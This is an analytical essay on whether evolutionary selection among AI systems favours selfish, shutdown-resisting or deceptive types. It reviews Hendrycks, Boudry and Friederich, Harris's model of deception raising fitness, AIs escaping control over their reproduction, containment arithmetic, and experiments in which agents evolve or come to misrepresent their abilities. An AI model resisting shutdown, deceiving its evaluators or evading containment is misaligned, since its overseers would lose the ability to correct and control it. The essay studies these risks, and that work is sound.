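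Suppose every journey covers 10 light years and takes 20 years, and one seed in 50 survives. A colony that waits 20 years before launching can launch 100 seeds and founds two new colonies on average. A colony that waits 15 years can launch only 50 and founds one on average. The 20-year type multiplies faster, but the 15-year type advances 10 light years every 35 years instead of every 40. After 1,400 years, the 15-year type is 400 light years from home, 50 ahead of the 20-year type, and it reaches each new region first.

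Frontier colonists thus turn their resources into seeds, nearly all of which die. Hanson also predicts that they will invest heavily in tough seeds, since a million seeds with twice the penetrating power are worth as much as a trillion plain ones. These predictions don't depend on why the colonists hurry. They might love exploration or dislike their neighbours, but only those who travel fast enough will be at the front.

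Astronomers had used selection to reach the opposite conclusion. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who expected that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive the limits of their home systems. Carl Sagan and William Newman similarly argued that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves before they could colonise much of the galaxy. These astronomers assumed selection favoured surviving at home, whereas Hanson assumed it favoured speed at the frontier. We can therefore predict little from selection until we specify what an agent has to do to leave successors.

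The prediction also requires competition to continue without interference. In a later paper, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate. Biologists can use selection to predict behaviour partly because living things coordinate only locally. *Space races* adds that the short journeys Hanson describes give selection many generations to act. Settlers who travel much farther at each step would go through few generations and might behave differently.

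### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the three conditions for natural selection, in the form that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave them, and adds two claims about the conditions under which people develop AI:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Later systems resemble earlier ones.
3. Some types spread more than others.
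4. Competition between companies and between armies gives humans less and less control over which types spread.
5. Selfish types spread more than types that put human interests first.

He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. The word doesn't imply a motive here. A male lion that kills other males' cubs has more cubs of its own, so the killing counts as selfish whether or not the lion wants descendants.

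Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because individuals, companies and armies need different things from them. He thinks this is more likely than a single system leaping overnight from incompetence to near-omnipotence. His argument would not apply to a singleton like the one Bostrom describes.

Hendrycks requires only some resemblance between successive systems for inheritance. Developers who train a system from scratch still reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before, and they imitate their rivals. This is enough for selection to occur, but how far its effects accumulate depends on how close the resemblance is. Yudkowsky raised this point when he objected to treating corporations as evolving organisms.

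The third premise is the easiest to accept, since some products obviously sell better than others. But Hendrycks points out that an AI may spread because it is useful, because it only appears useful, or because it is hard to remove. If two AIs do the same work, and one is easy to switch off while the other is part of everything its owner does, the owner is more likely to keep the second.

Hendrycks supports the fourth premise with a story about delegation. People check an AI's work carefully at first. After months without a mistake, they stop checking because it slows them down. They then replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, and give the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire people. Companies that refuse lose business to those that agree. Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and cites as evidence the move from chess programs such as Deep Blue,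 whose rules engineers could inspect, to deep-learning systems that perform better but nobody fully understands.

Hendrycks begins his case for the fifth premise by comparing an AI constrained never to break the law with one constrained only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has every option the first has, and more, so he infers that it will generally do better. This inference applies the monotonicity step from Omohundro's derivation of the resource drive to success in copying. It has the same weakness, because extra options help an AI spread only if it uses them in ways that lead to more copies. An AI that bankrupts its owner by breaking the law, for example, may leave no copies.

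Hendrycks then considers why selection often produces cooperation in nature, and argues that the same causes would not protect humans. Animals cooperate partly because favours are returned, but an AI would gain little from our favours once it was far more capable than we are. Animals also help their kin, and AIs would be more closely related to one another than to us. Finally, cooperative groups defeat less cooperative ones, but a group of AIs might do better without human members. These arguments apply mainly to AIs that no longer depend on people. As long as people provide the hardware and money and decide what to copy, an AI has a great deal to gain from pleasing them.

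### What gets copied

The robot with four possible outcomes shows how much depends on those decisions. When Turner and colleagues' kind of count gives every rearrangement of its rewards equal weight, a patient robot prefers to be switched off for one goal in four. Let this be the starting point of a population, so that 25% of designs choose "off" and 75% stay on. Each design passes its goal on unchanged, and designs that stay on leave 10% more successors. After n generations, the share choosing "off" is

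0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 1.1ⁿ)

After 20 generations, the share of designs that accept shutdown is about 5%. Such a design can still have successors, because its developers can copy its files after they switch it off. If developers prefer these designs and give them the 10% advantage instead, their share rises to about 69%.

| Share choosing "off" at the start | Type with the 10% advantage | Share choosing "off" after 20 generations | After 100 generations |
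|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Staying on | 5% | 0.002% |
| 25% | "Off" | 69% | 99.98% |
| 99% | Staying on | 94% | 0.7% |

In the last row, the designers have made 99 designs in 100 accept shutdown, but designs that stay on still become the majority after 49 generations. The result of selection depends on what gets copied, unlike the theorem's conclusion, which depends on how goals are spread among possible agents. With faithful inheritance, a constant advantage and enough time, the initial spread hardly matters as long as it includes both types.

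Imperfect inheritance limits the effect. Suppose that in every generation developers give one in five new designs a goal drawn at random from the original distribution. With a 10% advantage for staying on, the share of designs choosing "off" then settles at about 19% instead of falling toward zero. If only one new design in 50 gets a random goal, the share settles at about 5%.

### Selection by breeders

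Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. The conditions cover every process in which some types leave more successors than others, including selective breeding. But the expectation that selection produces selfish creatures comes from wild animals, which nobody breeds.

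Dogs meet all three conditions. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people often dies or leaves no puppies. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated by this criterion, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

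Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have selected some dogs for aggression, and an army might select AI systems for killing efficiently. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the selectors want. The 69% in the table illustrates the same point.

They also argue that AI development differs from typical Darwinian evolution in ways that weaken selection. Developers borrow features from unrelated systems, so lines of descent become tangled. They can also replace a design outright instead of changing it gradually, and they can partly predict what a change will do.

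Boudry and Friederich's argument barely addresses Omohundro, because they group his 2008 paper with Bostrom and Turner under instrumental convergence, which they declare outside their scope. This classification does not account for Omohundro's own claim that competition makes agents rational.

Markets are a harder case for the domestication reply, because competition among many buyers and sellers can produce results that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power as competitive industries that became safer. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI has a much wider range of uses than these technologies and is harder to understand. But they note that, although some of the potatoes farmers bred were poisonous, farmers bred plants for centuries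 without understanding genetics.

The comparison with airlines works best for failures that everyone can see. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". If customers can't tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, they will reward both.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this concern mathematically. In the model, AI programs design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. Harris shows that if both real capability and deceiving the human evaluators add to fitness, selection will increase both capability and deception. For example, a program with a capability of 7 that gains 3 points by deception scores 10, and receives more computing power than an honest program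 with a capability of 8. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement.

Boudry and Friederich had considered the argument from deception and found it circular. They reasoned that an AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. Harris's result avoids this circularity because the programs in his model need no intentions. If some systems happen to seem better than they are, people will copy them more often. But this explains only the spread of misleading behaviour, which is very different from a wish to dominate.

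Human control over fitness doesn't even guarantee that fitness rises. Harris uses the full form of Price's equation, which adds an effect of inheritance to the covariance that Yudkowsky used:

Δz = cov(v, z) + E(z′ − z)

As before, z is a trait and v is relative fitness. The new symbol z′ is the trait's average value among a program's successors, and E is an average over the programs that gives more weight to those that leave more successors. The added term can be large and negative if programs design successors worse than themselves.

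A program's long-run success therefore depends on what its descendants are like. If a program leaves three successors and each descendant after that leaves only one, it has three descendants in the fifth generation, while a program whose line doubles every generation has 32. Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness is bounded and every program has some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that continues its line unchanged.

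### Reproduction without supervision

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case, where AIs copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for computing time and money over many generations. Selection could then produce systems that seek to dominate and resist being switched off. They call this going feral, by analogy with domestic animals that escape and breed freely. They add that even then, very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

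In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 warning about AI capable of evolving, the biologists and AI researcher Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral. He notes that most of the AI techniques they describe in the breeder category, such as repeatedly varying and selecting system prompts or whole models, leave humans in charge of the benchmarks.

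The two sides disagree more about how stable that control is. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AIs escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, reports that they recommend "absolute and complete" central human control over reproduction.

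Control that misses some copies can still work, provided that no variant leaves more than one successor per round on average. Suppose every unauthorised AI makes one copy of itself per round, and defenders then remove 90% of all copies, old and new. Each AI leaves 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 successors on average, so the type dies out. If a variant is harder to detect and defenders remove only 40%, it leaves 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and one such AI becomes about 9,100 on average after 50 rounds. The disagreement is then about whether such a variant will appear and whether defenders can adapt in time.

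Boudry treats computer viruses and worms as a natural experiment on this question. They have spread by themselves since the 1980s but haven't taken over the internet, because an industry works to remove them. But in their paper, he and Friederich classify most computer viruses as reproducing without any source of variation. If that is right, viruses show that defenders can contain programs that copy themselves, but they are a weak test of what happens when such programs also evolve.

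### Selection among language-model agents

Until recently, people had to make most of this argument by analogy. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created the three conditions. Each population had 20 agents, all running the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

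Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it lost 500 for a wrong answer. In another, it lost nothing for mistakes but paid 1 unit for each token, the word fragments that a language model writes. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral condition, they removed two agents at random each round and also chose at random which agents' prompts to rewrite for the replacements. They ran each condition ten times.

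| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The fine strongly rewards accuracy. An agent must be right 80% of the time to break even, and one that is right 37% of the time loses an average of 215 units a round. Charging for tokens favoured short answers, but it also made most of them wrong. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The surviving prompts in this market included the instruction "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, the entire final population descended from a single founding agent.

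No agent planned these changes. The experimenters never told the agents how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt, and gave them no feedback or memory. The neutral condition helps separate the effects of selection from any effect of the rewriting itself. Accuracy rose in that condition too, but with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. Based on a comparison of the final rounds, Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the two changes in accuracy and the fall in token use to selection, but not the rise in token use in the market with fines.

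Their result supports part of each side's case. People set the payment rules, so Boudry and Friederich could call the process domestication, and each market produced the trait it paid for. But charging for tokens produced agents that were nearly useless to a customer who wanted correct answers. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that such agents would do badly wherever somebody checked their work. The experiment doesn't test the drives, because no agent had a way to resist removal or to acquire anything beyond its fee. It also used one model, one kind of task, and settings the experimenters had adjusted in a pilot.

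Pilgrim and colleagues summarise several related experiments. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a repeated donation game for ten generations, with the more successful half surviving each time. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no neutral condition, so some of the change may have come from how the models rewrote their strategies. El and Zou (2025) found more harmful behaviour in models they had trained to win an audience's approval. In a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. These agents rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their results, so the change came from individual learning rather than selection in a population.

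Self-replicating programs can also become less destructive under selection. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), programs must use resources to copy themselves and solve tasks together to gain energy. They evolve non-destructive strategies, which persist. This counts against any general rule that selection favours selfishness, though it fits Hendrycks's narrower claim that cooperation lasts as long as the partners need each other.

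### Joining the strands

One way to combine the two arguments is to use selection to explain where the competent agents assumed by the theorems come from. Boudry and Friederich grant that evolution can produce agents that reason from means to ends. Such agents could then work out that staying switched on and gathering resources would serve their goals. Hanson's account of colonists already combines the two kinds of explanation. The colonists choose where to land, how long to stay and how far to send their seeds, based on their preferences and what they expect other colonies to do. Selection determines which preferences the colonists at the frontier have.

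But selection doesn't always produce capable agents. In the market that charged for tokens, selection reduced the share of correct answers from 37% to 10%. Where it does produce capable agents, it also changes which goals they have. After 20 generations of selection, the theorems' equal weighting of goals no longer describes the population in the example. One would instead have to count the goals that survive selection, much as Krakovna and Kramar counted the goals that survive training.

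A more ambitious proposal would apply retargetability to selection itself. This is an informal extension of Turner and Tadepalli's idea, not one they make themselves. Suppose the four types of robot leave 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 successors per generation, in some order. The type with the highest rate eventually takes over. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, that type is one that stays on, which is the same count as for rewards.

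One can't rearrange copying rates as freely as rewards. A reward function may assign any number to any state, but copying rates depend on how agents come to be copied. If robots must earn the money for their own copies, a robot that is off leaves no copies, so the six orders that favour being off are impossible. Staying on then wins in every remaining case, but this is because a robot that is off can't earn, not because more orders favour staying on. If people make the copies, all 24 orders may be possible, but people will have reasons for choosing among them, and counting the orders doesn't show which one they will choose.

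In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, changing the payment rule sent populations that started out alike in opposite directions, so the selection process was retargetable to some extent. But accuracy and token use moved together, so the experimenters could not adjust one without affecting the other. Such links between traits limit the possible swaps, and the proof of the theorem requires enough swaps.

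Rational choice could in turn strengthen selection, because agents that guard their goals would try to pass them on. This would only partly meet Harris's locking condition, since an agent may keep its goal while redesigning everything else, and Salib doubts that AIs could reliably pass on even their goals. Harris avoids attributing intentions to the programs in his model, so the link between rational choice and his condition is an inference from his theorem.

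Some current work models selection and individual learning together. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) builds on a model by Brennan and Lo in which natural selection favours inherited behaviour that makes a population grow faster, and studies how inheriting acquired improvements changes the speed of adaptation. One companion paper examines how selection and learning together affect an AI agent's choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. A robot faces such a choice when accepting shutdown would come at the expense of its task. Another companion paper considers when selection in interacting populations of humans and AIs leads to AI behaviour that benefits humans, and whether that behaviour lasts.

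### Counting each pressure once

Anyone who combines the rational-agent and evolutionary arguments also has to avoid counting the same pressure twice. Omohundro argued in 2014 that competition leads designers to build rational systems, and that rational systems seek resources. Customers may buy resource-seeking systems only because those systems plan well. If so, competition in favour of resource-seeking systems is part of the pressure Omohundro described, not a further cause.

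Suppose that good planning gives a design 10% more successors per generation, and that every good planner also seeks resources. Over 20 generations, the ratio of planners to other designs grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 7, and resource-seeking spreads with them. An analyst who wrongly credits resource-seeking with a separate 10% advantage would calculate a factor of 1.21²⁰, or about 45.

Hendrycks argues that power-seeking raises fitness partly because an AI with more influence and resources will be better at achieving its creator's goals, so people will adopt it more widely. This is Omohundro's instrumental argument with an added step about copying. If extra resources didn't help with the tasks people give to AIs, both arguments would be weaker, so their agreement on this point is not independent confirmation. An experiment could separate the effects by comparing planners that seek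 resources with equally good planners that don't, and measuring which type people copy more.
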